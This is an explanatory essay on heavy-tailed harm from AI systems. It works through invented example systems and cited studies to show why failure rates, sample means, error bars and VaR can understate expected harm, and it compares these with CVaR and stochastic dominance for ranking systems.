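# Heavy-tailed harm from AI decisions, and why the average harm per decision can mislead

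## What does it mean for harm to be heavy-tailed?

A quantity has a heavy tail when its extreme values, though rare, occur far more often than they would under a bell curve, so that a few cases can account for most of the total. Wealth and the sizes of earthquakes and wars are heavy-tailed, and some AI safety researchers think harm from AI systems is too. A system that answers questions, approves loans or runs software may make millions of decisions a day, with nearly all of them doing no damage and a handful doing enormous damage. Someone who compares two such systems by how often they fail, or by how much harm they did in a trial, may therefore choose the more harmful one.

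Two invented systems show how. System A does 1 unit of harm in 1 of every 1,000 decisions and none in the rest. System B does 1 unit in 1 of every 10,000 decisions and, in 1 of every 10 billion, 100 million units. B fails ten times less often than A. Its average harm per decision is nevertheless ten times higher:

- A: 1/1,000 × 1 = 0.001 units
- B: 1/10,000 × 1 + 1/10,000,000,000 × 100,000,000 = 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101 units

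Suppose each system makes 100 million decisions a day. A does about 100,000 units of harm a day, and B does about 10,000 except when its disaster happens, about once in 100 days. On the other 99 days or so, an inspector who reads the day's logs will find B ten times safer. In an average 100-day period, A does 10 million units of harm and B does 101 million, of which 100 million come from one decision.

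### Failure, severity and the unit of harm

A moral failure is a decision by an AI system that wrongs or harms someone and that a conscientious agent in its place would have avoided. The failure rate is the share of decisions that do harm of any size, and severity is how much harm a failure does. Mean per-decision harm is total harm divided by the number of decisions, which equals the failure rate times the mean severity. This is 0.001 × 1 for A and 0.0001 × 101 for B. B's average failure does about 101 units of harm, although all but one in a million of B's failures do exactly 1 unit.

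Moral failures and harmful decisions overlap, but they are not the same. A decision may cause harm that no conscientious agent could have prevented, which raises the failure rate even though it isn't a moral failure. A lie that harms nobody is still a moral failure, but it would not appear in a count of damage. Most of the available studies count something narrower than either, such as factual errors, harmful text, or actions an agent had no permission to take.

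Many of those events never harm anyone. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed and so far unvalidated method for evaluating deployed systems, therefore defines expected loss as the product of three factors: the chance that the system fails, the chance that the failure harms someone despite the safeguards, and the mean severity of that harm. A customer-service agent that tries to pay out a forbidden refund has failed in this sense, but if a check on the server blocks the payment, nobody loses money. The failure rate of A or B combines the first two factors.

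The failure rate also depends on what counts as one decision. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adapts a scheme from bank lending, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by a "blast radius", the counterpart of a lender's exposure. If an agent works through T steps before anyone reviews it, with a chance h of a harmful action at each step, the probability of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With h at 1 in 1,000, that is 9.5% over 100 steps and 18.1% over 200. The paper describes this growth as faster than proportional, but under its own formula, doubling the steps slightly less than doubles the probability. The same agent therefore has a far higher failure rate per task than per step, so a comparison has to use one measure or the other throughout.

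Severity is a harder problem, because an average needs a common unit. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define the harm to one person as how far the utility of their outcome falls below either a default level or the utility of the outcome under an alternative action, whichever is lower. They point out that adding up these harms assumes that a harm of 1 to one person should count the same as a harm of 1 to another.

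Deaths, money and violated rights have no common unit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts, used a five-level severity scale. Its top level, "catastrophic", covers more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these anchors may not be equivalent, and that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The ratio of money to lives also changes between levels. The upper limit of "substantial" is 99 casualties or $100 million, about $1 million per casualty, while the upper limit of "severe" is 1 million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues needed some scale to get estimates at all, and they are open about its limits,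 but nobody could compute a trustworthy mean from it.

Some schemes don't try to measure different kinds of harm on a common numerical scale. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for scoring AI incidents, uses only the order of severities, so it can show that one harm is worse than another but not how many times worse. Srivastava does arithmetic only on harms with a true ratio scale (dollars, hours of outage, persons affected) and doesn't convert the rest into prices, asking instead how likely a failure is to reach a stated level. The example of A and B avoided this problem by assuming that all harm could be counted in the same "units". With real data, the defensible course is to study deaths and financial losses as separate distributions, which may have different tails.

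### Light tails and heavy ones

The survival function, S(x) = P(X > x), describes a tail by giving the chance that the harm X from one failure exceeds x. For system A, it drops from 1 to 0 at 1 unit. For system B, it drops from 1 to one in a million at 1 unit and stays at that level until 100 million units. Strictly speaking, B has no heavy tail, since its harm can't exceed 100 million units. B is a simplified example that puts all of its large harms at a single size, whereas a real tail would spread over all the sizes in between.

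Human height has a light tail, and no one is ten times taller than average. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the tallest adult man on record as 272 cm and the shortest as 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. Wealth has a much heavier tail, and the paper puts the richest American's fortune in 2003 at $46 billion.

Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, compares height with wealth. If two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each. If two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is closer to $35,999,000 and $1,000 than to $18 million each. Heights follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, in which the chance of a value more than three standard deviations above the mean is 0.00135. The chance of two such values is about 1.8 in a million, while the chance of a single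 value beyond six standard deviations is about one in a billion. Large totals under a normal distribution therefore come from several fairly unusual values together, whereas under a heavy-tailed distribution they come from one extreme value.

Assuming that heavy-tailed data follow a normal distribution leads to large errors. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) applies the normal distribution to the populations of American cities. If it held, we would expect the largest city to be about the size of Indianapolis, with some 780,000 people, but New York had 8 million.

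The exact dividing line is the exponential distribution, under which doubling x squares the survival probability: if the chance of exceeding 10 units is 1 in 1,000, the chance of exceeding 20 is 1 in a million. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its survival function falls more slowly than every exponential, however gentle. A power-law tail, also called a fat tail, is a narrower thing. There the chance of exceeding x falls like x to the power of minus alpha, so doubling x always divides the chance by the same number, 2^alpha, no matter how far out one already is. The exponent alpha is the tail index, and a smaller alpha means a heavier tail. (Usage varies. Taleb avoids the phrase "heavy tails" altogether and reserves "fat" for the extreme cases.)

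The lognormal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve, lies between the two. It is heavy-tailed but has no power-law tail, and all its moments, including the mean and variance, are finite. The table compares one example of each kind. All three have a median of 1 unit, and the natural logarithm of the lognormal quantity has a standard deviation of 2.

| Chance of exceeding | Exponential | Lognormal | Power law, alpha = 1 |
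|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 20 |
| 100 units | 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 94 | 1 in 200 |
| 1,000 units | 1 in 10^301 | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10,000 units | practically nil | 1 in 485,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

Up to 100 units, the lognormal is the worse of the two heavy tails. The power law overtakes it at a little under 500 units, and the gap keeps widening after that. An analyst whose records stop at 100 units could easily mistake one for the other, and the mistake would matter only for events not yet on record. Taleb warns against taking a lognormal fit as good news, because the lognormal behaves like a thin-tailed distribution when its variance is low and like a very thick-tailed one when its variance is high. Newman lists several broad distributions that are not power laws, including the abundance of North American bird species, which spans five orders of magnitude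 and is probably lognormal.

### The Pareto distribution and its tail index

The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution. It has a smallest possible value, x_m, and above it

P(X > x) = (x_m / x)^alpha.

This explains why the pair of fortunes in Taleb's example is lopsided. If x_m and alpha are both 1, the chance that two independent values both exceed 100 is 1 in 10,000. The chance that a single value exceeds 200 is 1 in 200, which is fifty times as likely.

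When alpha is above 1, the mean is alpha × x_m / (alpha − 1). With x_m at 1 unit, an alpha of 3 gives a mean of 1.5, an alpha of 2 gives 2, an alpha of 1.1 gives 11 and an alpha of 1.01 gives 101. System B also has a mean severity of 101, but half of all failures under the distribution with an alpha of 1.01 would do less than 2 units of harm. As alpha approaches 1, the mean grows without limit while the median hardly changes.

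When alpha is 2 or below, the variance is infinite, and so is the standard deviation, which is normally used to estimate how far a sample average may stray from the true mean. When alpha is 1 or below, the mean is infinite too. Any actual set of records still has a finite average, but Newman explains that this average varies enormously from one set to the next, so it can't reliably predict what the next set will contain.

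Such values occur in real data. Newman's estimates, converted to the tail index by subtracting 1 from his exponents, are 1.30 for the populations of American cities, 1.09 for the largest American fortunes and 0.80 for the intensity of wars, measured in battle deaths relative to population. The standard error on the wealth figure is 0.04. Raising or lowering the index by that much puts the mean at about 9 or 21 times the minimum, respectively.

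The mean number of deaths can't be infinite, because no event can kill more people than are alive. But even with this ceiling, the mean can depend mostly on the assumed worst case. Suppose alpha is 0.8, the minimum is 1 death, and any event above the ceiling is counted as equal to it. The mean is then about 75 deaths with a ceiling of 1 million and about 470 with a ceiling of 8 billion.

The tail index also shows how concentrated the harm is. Under a formula that Newman applies to wealth, the worst 1% of failures would do about 5% of all harm if alpha were 3, and about 66% if alpha were 1.1.

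Whether harm is heavy-tailed depends on the scale used to measure it. If an analyst treats the badness of an event as growing with the square of the number of victims, the tail index halves. An alpha of 1.6 then becomes 0.8, and the mean is no longer finite. If the analyst instead records severity in tenfold steps, as many rating scales roughly do, a Pareto tail becomes an exponential one, which is not heavy.

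### Two separate claims

The worry about averages combines two claims. The first is empirical, that the severity of AI failures is heavy-tailed. The second is statistical and ethical, that the mean is a poor guide if severity is heavy-tailed. Writers often move between the two without distinguishing them.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report that makes the case for an AI insurance market, is about the first. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model could hit thousands of policyholders at once. The report calls these "textbook conditions for heavy-tailed loss distributions". It adds that the worst incidents seem to be getting worse, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025 and 2026. The report infers a heavy tail from these conditions, without fitting a distribution to loss data. The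 worst incidents would also get worse under a light-tailed distribution if the number of decisions, or the typical stakes, kept growing.

Navaie (2026) states in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that when losses have a long tail, the tail, rather than mean performance, summarises what matters. He assumes the tail is fat and does not measure it.

Even granted that premise, the claim applies to the mean that a tester can observe, which under a heavy tail may stay far from the true mean for a very long time. In the example of A and B, the true means of 0.001 and 0.0101 correctly rank B as the more dangerous system, but the failure rate and the average over a run of ordinary days are misleading.

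The ethical objection to using the mean would hold even if we had perfect knowledge of the harms. The mean treats 100 million units of harm from one decision as exactly as bad as 100 million separate harms of 1 unit. Many people would disagree, which is one reason for the interest in measures such as conditional value at risk, the average harm in the worst few per cent of cases. The objection doesn't depend on heavy tails either. Beckers and colleagues imagine two policies that each do 1 unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One harms people at random, while the other harms only members of the same poor minority. Hardly anyone would call the policies equally bad, even though their total and mean harms are identical and no individual harm is extreme.

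## Why does a small test usually understate expected harm?

A test usually understates expected harm because it usually misses the rare events that do most of the harm. Suppose a system has one kind of disaster, which strikes with probability p in each decision. An evaluator samples n decisions, independently and from the same mix that the system will meet in use. Each decision avoids the disaster with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n avoid it is

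(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np),

where the approximation is good for small p. If n is a tenth of 1/p, the test misses the disaster 90% of the time. At n = 1/p it still misses 37% of the time, and the figure falls to 5% only at n = 3/p.

System B from the previous section causes a disaster once in 10 billion decisions. A test of a million decisions would miss it 99.99% of the time. The evaluator would need 30 billion decisions, or 300 days of B's traffic, for a 95% chance of seeing one.

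In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) use this argument to criticise the random testing of agents trained by trial and error. They imagine a car company that thinks one crash by its self-driving car would outweigh the benefits of 100 million crash-free miles. The car should stay off the road if it crashes more often than once per 100 million miles. The company would need to test it for more than 100 million miles to find out, because a car with exactly that crash rate has a 37% chance of completing that distance without a crash.

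The paper's appendix correctly gives e^(−c) as the limiting chance that a test of c/p experiments detects no failures, but then wrongly states that this chance is more than 50% even with 2/p experiments. It is about 14%, because e^(−2) is about 0.14, and it exceeds 50% only when the test has fewer than about 0.69/p experiments. The error makes random testing seem to need about three times as many experiments as it does, which matters little when a realistic test is thousands of times too small.

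### The rule of three

In practice the evaluator doesn't know p. What she has is a test of n decisions with no failures in it, and she wants to know how high the failure rate could still be. She can look for the rate at which a clean test would be a 1-in-20 event:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and p ≈ 3/n.

If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At any rate above that bound, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. After 1,500 decisions without a failure, the bound is 1 in 500. A car company would need 300 million miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars crash less than once per 100 million miles. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

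The 3/n bound applies only to the failure rate. To bound expected harm, the evaluator has to multiply it by the largest severity a failure could have. Suppose she sees no disaster in a million decisions by system B. The disaster rate is then at most 3 in a million, and since a disaster does 100 million units of harm, her bound on the harm from disasters is 300 units per decision. The true figure is 0.01. System A, which has frequent small failures, does 0.001 units of harm per decision. To show that another system's disasters add less than that, she would need 300 billion decisions without a disaster, which would take more than eight years at 100 million a day. If she can't put a limit on severity, a test without failures gives her no upper bound on expected harm.

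Uesato and colleagues make the dependence on the worst case explicit with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent losses between 0 and a is likely to stray from the true mean. To keep the true mean from exceeding the average by more than ε, except with probability δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ a² × ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

The number of test trips required by Hoeffding's inequality grows with the square of the largest loss. If a crash does 100 million times as much harm as anything that happens on a normal trip, Uesato and colleagues conclude, the company needs 10^16 times as many test trips. Far fewer would be enough, because the inequality has to cover every distribution of losses within the range, including one in which half of all trips end in a crash. If crashes happen about once in 100 million trips, the requirement grows roughly in proportion to the largest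 loss, so the company needs about 100 million times as many test trips, which is still more than it can afford.

### When severity follows a power law

System B has only two sizes of harm, so a test either contains the disaster or doesn't. With a power law there is always something larger than the test has reached. Let severity follow a Pareto distribution with minimum x_m and tail index alpha above 1, and let n now count recorded failures, not decisions. (At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a thousand failures take about 10 million decisions.)

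The level that a failure exceeds once in n draws, on average, is x_m × n^(1/alpha). Failures above a level x contribute a share (x_m / x)^(alpha − 1) of the mean. Putting the first expression into the second gives the share of mean severity that lies above the once-in-n level:

n^−(1 − 1/alpha).

| Tail index (alpha) | Share of the mean above the once-in-1,000 level | Share above the once-in-a-million level | Failures needed to bring the share down to 10% |
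|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 53% | 28% | 100 billion |
| 1.2 | 32% | 10% | 1 million |
| 1.5 | 10% | 1% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 3% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.01% | 32 |

An evaluator who observes a thousand failures can learn nearly everything about the mean harm if alpha is 3, but if alpha is 1.1, over half of the mean comes from failures so severe that she would expect to see only one of them.

In the row for 1.2, with a minimum of 1 unit, the mean severity is 6 units and the once-in-1,000 level is 316 units. By the same formula as before, about 37% of samples of 1,000 failures contain nothing above that level, and those samples average about 4.1 units. A sample that does contain a failure above 316 units still tends to average less than 6, because that failure is usually too small to raise the average enough. Failures above 316 units average about 1,900 units, but half of them are below about 560.

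### Unbiased, and usually too low

The sample mean is still unbiased in the statistician's sense. If the true mean is finite, the average of the sample means over all possible tests equals it exactly. For example, a million-decision test of system B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the disaster. The measured harm is about 100 units per decision if the disaster occurs, some ten thousand times the true mean, and otherwise about 0.0001, a hundredth of the true mean. Weighted by their probabilities, these results average to the true mean of 0.0101. But an evaluator runs only one test, which will almost certainly give the lower figure.

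Power laws behave the same way. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) calculates that more than 90% of single outcomes look better than the true mean when the tail index is 1.15, the value that corresponds to 20% of causes producing 80% of effects. In the paper's lognormal example, which isn't a power law, the share is 84% when the logarithm has a standard deviation of 2.

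Averaging many failures reduces the error, but slowly. When alpha is between 1 and 2, the sum of many draws, suitably centred and scaled, approaches a stable distribution, which keeps its shape when independent copies of it are added together. *Stable distributions* (Janson, 2011) gives the scale of such a sum as n^(1/alpha), so the average's typical error shrinks like n^−(1 − 1/alpha), the expression in the table above. Under a normal distribution, the error shrinks like 1/√n, and cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as much data. With an alpha of 1.2 it takes a million times as much, and with 1.1 it takes 100 billion times as much.

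Collecting more data also makes the underestimate smaller but not less likely. *The lower tail problem for homogeneous functionals of stable processes* gives the probability that a stable process with only upward jumps lies above its mean as 1 − 1/alpha. In large samples of one-sided harm, the sample mean therefore falls below the true mean with a probability close to 1/alpha, which is 83% for an alpha of 1.2 and 91% for an alpha of 1.1.

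Taleb calculated how many observations it takes to match the accuracy of 30 observations from a normal distribution. For one-sided stable distributions, it takes 737 when alpha is 1.5, about 1.9 million when it is 1.25, and about 190 trillion when it is 1.125. An evaluator with a few hundred failures can hardly tell 1.25 from 1.125, even though the two require vastly different amounts of data. Taleb also found that the mean number of casualties per war implied by a fitted tail is 3.3 to 3.8 times the mean of the recorded wars, depending on the smallest war counted. Those ratios rely on extrapolating beyond the largest war on record.

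When alpha is 1 or below, there is no true mean for the average to approach, and the average drifts upward as failures accumulate. Below 1, it grows like n^(1/alpha − 1) under Janson's scaling. If alpha is 0.8, the figure for wars in the previous section, the average would typically be ten times as high in a record with 10,000 times as many failures. If alpha is 0.5, the average grows in proportion to the number of failures. An evaluator who saw the average harm per failure rise every year might conclude that the system was deteriorating, even though its distribution had never changed. Actual harm has a ceiling, so the average must eventually stop rising, but a test may be far too short to reach that point.

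Small tests occasionally overestimate harm, which also causes problems. If a disaster happens during a short trial, the measured mean may be thousands of times too high, and a company might withdraw a system that was safer than its replacement. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) considers subtracting a fixed margin from the sample mean to correct overestimates, but finds this inadequate for heavy-tailed data, where a single outlier can raise the mean by far more than the margin.

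### Error bars and trimmed outliers

Evaluators normally report an error bar with an average, but the bar can be far too narrow to include the true mean. They usually divide the sample's standard deviation by √n to get the standard error, then extend the bar about two standard errors to either side. In a million-decision test of B, an evaluator would typically record 100 failures of 1 unit each. The sample mean is 0.0001, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the standard error is 0.00001, so she reports a 95% interval from 0.00008 to 0.00012. The true mean is 0.0101, which is a thousand standard errors above the sample mean.

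Her standard error was too small because she estimated the spread from the same decisions that had missed the disaster. The true standard deviation of B's harm is 1,000 units, nearly all of it due to the disaster, and the correct standard error for her test is 1 unit, or 100,000 times what she reported. A test that misses the disaster therefore produces both a low average and a narrow error bar, so the most misleading tests look the most precise. A power law with an alpha of 2 or below has an infinite standard deviation, so there is no correct standard error to estimate.

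The bootstrap is a popular alternative to the formula. The analyst draws new samples at random from the recorded data, recalculates the estimate for each and measures how much the results vary. But no resampled value can be larger than the largest one on record. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) tests how well resampled data can predict the probability of a rare event. When the data came from a distribution with a tail index of 5, more than three quarters of the estimates were over 70% too low. With an index of 10, most were within 50% of the true probability. The experiment estimated probabilities rather than average harm, and a tail with an index of 5 is light compared with those in the table.

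A single enormous value makes an average unstable, so analysts commonly remove the most extreme observations or cap them at a high percentile (winsorizing). This makes sense when the extreme values are mistakes, and Taleb recommends checking whether an outlier is a clerical error or a computer glitch. If the value is real, he argues, removing it distorts the expectation and discards information.

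For an alpha of 1.2 and a minimum of 1 unit, dropping the worst 1% of failures removes 46% of the true mean, and the average of the rest settles at about 3.2 units instead of 6. Capping the worst 1% at the 99th percentile gives about 3.7. Both estimates vary much less from one test to the next than the ordinary average does, but they converge to values well below the true mean. An evaluator who trimmed the logs of systems A and B could therefore discard the disaster and continue to rank B as the safer system.

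She might first check whether trimming would matter by measuring what share of the recorded harm came from the worst 1% of failures. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (2014) shows that, for Pareto-type tails, the share measured in a sample is on average lower than the true one. Her check would therefore also tend to understate how concentrated the harm is, particularly in small samples.

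### Random testing of simulated agents

The experiments of Uesato and colleagues show how quickly random testing reaches the limits described by the missed-event formula, even in simulations that are easy to run. One agent steered a car round randomly generated tracks in a racing simulator and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated human body and failed if it fell. All failures counted equally, so the experiments measured failure rates but not severity, and none of the failures were moral ones.

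In the median case, the humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, after training on somewhat fewer than 300,000. A random test would therefore need about 330,000 episodes, more than the agent trained on, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. Most evaluations are much shorter and would have found no falls.

To get round this, Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which starting positions were dangerous. It learned from the falls of earlier versions of the agent, saved during training, which fell far more often. They then drew 10,000 starting positions at random (1,000 tracks for the car), tested the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

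| | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, random testing (median) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find one failure, guided search (median) | 5 | 33 |
| Median reduction | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| The same, guided sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

The lower rows of the table are more relevant to expected harm. Searching for failures inflates the failure rate because it concentrates on dangerous cases. To correct for this, the researchers used importance sampling, which keeps the estimate unbiased. They weighted each failure by how likely its starting position was in ordinary use, divided by how likely it was under the guided sampling. The savings (about 14-fold for the car and 34-fold for the humanoid) are smaller than for finding a single failure because the sampling has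 to cover every kind of failure, not just the easiest to find.

The researchers also tried to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent. In a random test of 500,000 episodes, 36 of the versions never fell, so it could not be used to choose between them. When the researchers ran each version for 160,000 episodes, all but two fell at least once. Guided sampling found a version more than three times as robust as the one chosen by the random test. Simply taking the last version would not have helped, because reliability did not improve steadily over training.

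The method depends on the earlier versions failing in ways related to the final one. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the final agent has a new kind of failure that the predictor rates as safe, guided sampling will rarely try it and will often underestimate the risk. They reply that random testing would be unlikely to find such a failure either. That is a fair reply for a simulated body that falls over, but it is less reassuring for a system whose worst failure does millions of times the harm of its usual ones, because the weaker versions that supply the predictor's examples may never have shown that failure. Later attempts to forecast the rare failures of language models face the same difficulty.

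## When do the mean, the median and tail measures rank systems differently?

An evaluator who knew exactly how often each of two systems causes each amount of harm might still be unable to say which was safer, because the answer can depend on whether she compares their means, medians or tail measures.

### Median, value at risk and CVaR

Let X be the harm from one decision. Value at risk at level p is the smallest amount that harm stays within with a probability of at least p:

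VaR_p = min { x : P(X ≤ x) ≥ p }.

The median is the VaR at 50%. The VaR at 99% is a level that harm exceeds in at most 1% of decisions, and it stays the same whether harm in that 1% is slightly above the level or a million times above it. Conditional value at risk does take this into account, because it averages all the VaRs from p upward:

CVaR_p = 1/(1 − p) × ∫ VaR_u du, with u running from p to 1.

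The CVaR at 99% is the average harm in the worst 1% of decisions, and the CVaR at 0% is the mean. Many finance papers use the term expected shortfall, which Acerbi and Tasche (2002) proved identical to CVaR in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*.

A popular shortcut defines CVaR as the average harm among cases at or above the VaR. This gives the right answer if harm varies continuously, but it can fail if many decisions do exactly the same amount of harm, as they do when nearly all of them do none. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* gives a definition that corrects for this. Written for harm, with v standing for VaR_p, it is

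CVaR_p = [ E(X × 1{X > v}) + v × (P(X ≤ v) − p) ] / (1 − p),

where 1{X > v} equals 1 if harm exceeds v and 0 otherwise. The first term covers the decisions worse than v, and the second adds just enough decisions at exactly v to fill the worst 1 − p.

At the 99.95% level, the tail is the worst 5 decisions in every 10,000. System A fails 10 times in 10,000, doing 1 unit of harm each time, so its tail contains only these failures. System B fails about once in 10,000, so most of its tail is harmless decisions and its VaR is 0. But the tail also contains all of B's harm, so its CVaR is 0.0101 / 0.0005, or about 20 units.

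| | System A | System B | Safer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 0 | tie |
| VaR at 99.95% | 1 | 0 | B |
| CVaR at 99.95% | 1 | 20.2 | A |
| Mean | 0.001 | 0.0101 | A |

The median harm of any system that fails less than half the time is 0, so the median can't distinguish between systems that anyone would consider using. The shortcut definition of CVaR would give B a value of 0.0101, because B's VaR is 0 and every decision does at least 0 harm. B would then look about a hundred times safer than A.

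The comparison by VaR depends heavily on the chosen level. The two systems have the same VaR up to the 99.9% level. B looks safer from there to about 99.99%, and then both have a VaR of 1 unit up to 99.99999999%. B looks more dangerous only above that level. B's CVaR is higher than A's at every level.

But at the usual levels, CVaR gives the evaluator no information about A and B beyond the mean. The worst 5% of decisions include every failure of either system, so the CVaR at 95% is 20 times the mean, as it is for any system that does harm in less than 5% of its decisions. For systems that rarely fail, she needs either a much higher level or a measure of severity among the failures alone.

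### Two systems that fail equally often

Systems C and D fail equally often, so only severity separates them. Both have Pareto severities. C has a minimum of 2 units and a tail index of 3, while D has a minimum of 1 unit and a tail index of 1.2. For a Pareto distribution,

VaR_p = x_m × (1 − p)^(−1/alpha), and CVaR_p = VaR_p × alpha / (alpha − 1).

The second formula holds only for alpha above 1. Under it, C's CVaR is 1.5 times its VaR at every level, and D's is 6 times its VaR.

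| Severity of a failure, in units | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| VaR at 75% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| VaR at 95% | 5.4 | 12.1 |
| VaR at 99% | 9.3 | 46.4 |
| CVaR at 95% | 8.1 | 72.8 |
| CVaR at 99% | 13.9 | 278 |
| Mean | 3 | 6 |

D's median failure does less harm than the other system's, but its mean harm per failure is twice as high. The quantiles cross at the 75th percentile, so D does better in the milder three quarters of failures and worse in the rest. If we drew one failure at random from each system, D's would be less harmful about 69% of the time, so an evaluation that counts wins in paired comparisons would favour D.

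D might also look better on average harm in a test of 30 failures. More than a third of such tests contain no failure above 17 units, and in those tests D averages about 2.7 units, less than C's true mean.

### When the curves cross

The survival function S(x), the chance that harm exceeds x, explains all these reversals. The mean of a non-negative harm is the area under its survival curve, and every VaR can be read off the same curve. If one system's curve never rises above the other's, that system does at least as well on the median, the mean, and VaR and CVaR at every level, so no reversal among these measures is possible. This condition is called first-order stochastic dominance.

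Two of the measures can therefore disagree only if the curves cross. C's curve starts above D's and falls below it at 3.2 units, so the VaRs change order at the 75th percentile. Some measures can still agree when the curves cross. C has both a lower mean than D and a lower CVaR at every level.

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, use a weaker condition to rank models whose curves cross. For harm, one system has second-order dominance over another if its CVaR is at or below the other's at every level. This includes the mean, which is the CVaR at 0%. They cite a standard result that every risk-averse agent who wants less harm will prefer the dominant system. By this test A beats B and C beats D, and we don't need to settle how risk-averse to be.

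The mean and CVaR disagree in a different kind of case. Suppose system E does 1 unit of harm in 10% of decisions and system F does 5 units in 1%. E's mean is 0.1 and F's is 0.05, so F is safer on average. But in the worst 1% of decisions, E averages 1 unit and F averages 5. The two systems have equal CVaR at the 95% level, and F's is lower below that level and higher above it. Someone has to decide how much the worst cases matter before choosing between E and F, and more data about the two systems would not settle that question.

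Neither E nor F has a heavy tail, so a reversal doesn't require one. A heavy tail also isn't enough to cause a reversal, because if C's minimum were 1 unit instead of 2, its curve would lie below D's throughout and C would do better on every measure. The danger arises when the system with the heavier tail does better in ordinary cases.

Nitsure and colleagues compared how different measures rank 12 language models. They scored the models' answers to about 5,000 instructions with eight automatic metrics, most of which compare an answer with an expected one. The scores measure how far models drift from instructions, not harm. The quantile curves gave no clear order, while the CVaR curves separated the models better. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure of how often one model beats another. It came close to last in all the other rankings.

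Flan-T5's result shows that counting wins can mislead, as does the example in which D would win 69% of comparisons against C. It doesn't show that averages mislead, because a win rate, unlike an average, ignores the size of each difference. The method also discards some information about severity, because it replaces each metric's value with its percentile among all the models' outputs before combining the metrics. An output a thousand times worse than any other would therefore score about the same as one that was only slightly worse.

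In a second experiment, Nitsure and colleagues generated about 200,000 completions from each of five openly available models and scored them for toxicity with an automated classifier. The first-order and second-order rankings agreed with few exceptions, and were identical on the combined set of toxic and non-toxic prompts.

### Why VaR can penalise pooling

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. In terms of harm, they are:

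- **Monotonicity:** a system that never does more harm than another has no higher risk.
- **Subadditivity:** the risk of two systems together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.
- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling every harm doubles the risk.
- **Translation invariance:** adding a fixed harm to every case raises the risk by that amount.

VaR lacks the second property. In an example from Acerbi and Tasche, two bonds never default at the same time. If each has a 4% chance of losing $100, the 95% VaR of each is $0, because the chance of a loss is below 5%. A bank that owns both has an 8% chance of losing $100, so its VaR is $100. If the bank put the bonds in two subsidiaries and added up their VaRs, it would report a risk of $0. The CVaR is $80 for each bond and $100 for the pair, which is less than the $160 sum. Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR is subadditive for any distribution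 with a finite expected loss.

For an AI system, pooling means adding up harm over many decisions. At the 99.9% level, the VaR of one decision by A is 0, but the VaR of two independent decisions together is 1, because the chance that at least one fails is almost 0.2%. An evaluator who approved each decision because its VaR was zero could therefore approve 100 million decisions a day, which together would cause about 100,000 units of harm.

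Pooling decisions can even reverse the ranking of A and B. B has the lower VaR at 99.95% per decision, but over a day of 100 million independent decisions, its VaR at that level is about 100 million units, against about 101,000 for A, because B has a disaster on nearly 1% of days. At 99%, daily VaR excludes that disaster, so B looks ten times safer than A (about 10,400 units against 100,700). Raising the level to 99.1% includes the disaster and makes B look about a thousand times worse than A. B's daily CVaR is about 100 million units at both levels. Acerbi and Tasche show that, in general, CVaR never jumps when the level changes slightly, whereas VaR can.

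Despite these problems, VaR remained popular in finance. The economist Daníelsson wrote that banks and their regulators clearly preferred it to expected shortfall, mainly because it needs less data and is easier to check against later results. The advantage is considerable when tails are heavy. With 1,000 recorded failures of system D, an evaluator can estimate the VaR at 95% from the roughly 50 failures at or above it. The severity of the worst failures doesn't affect this estimate, but it greatly affects CVaR. Failures above the once-in-1,000 level contribute about 32% of D's mean severity and 52% of its CVaR at 95%, so CVaR is even more exposed than the mean to events that a test misses. If alpha is 1 or below, CVaR and the mean are both infinite, while VaR is still finite.

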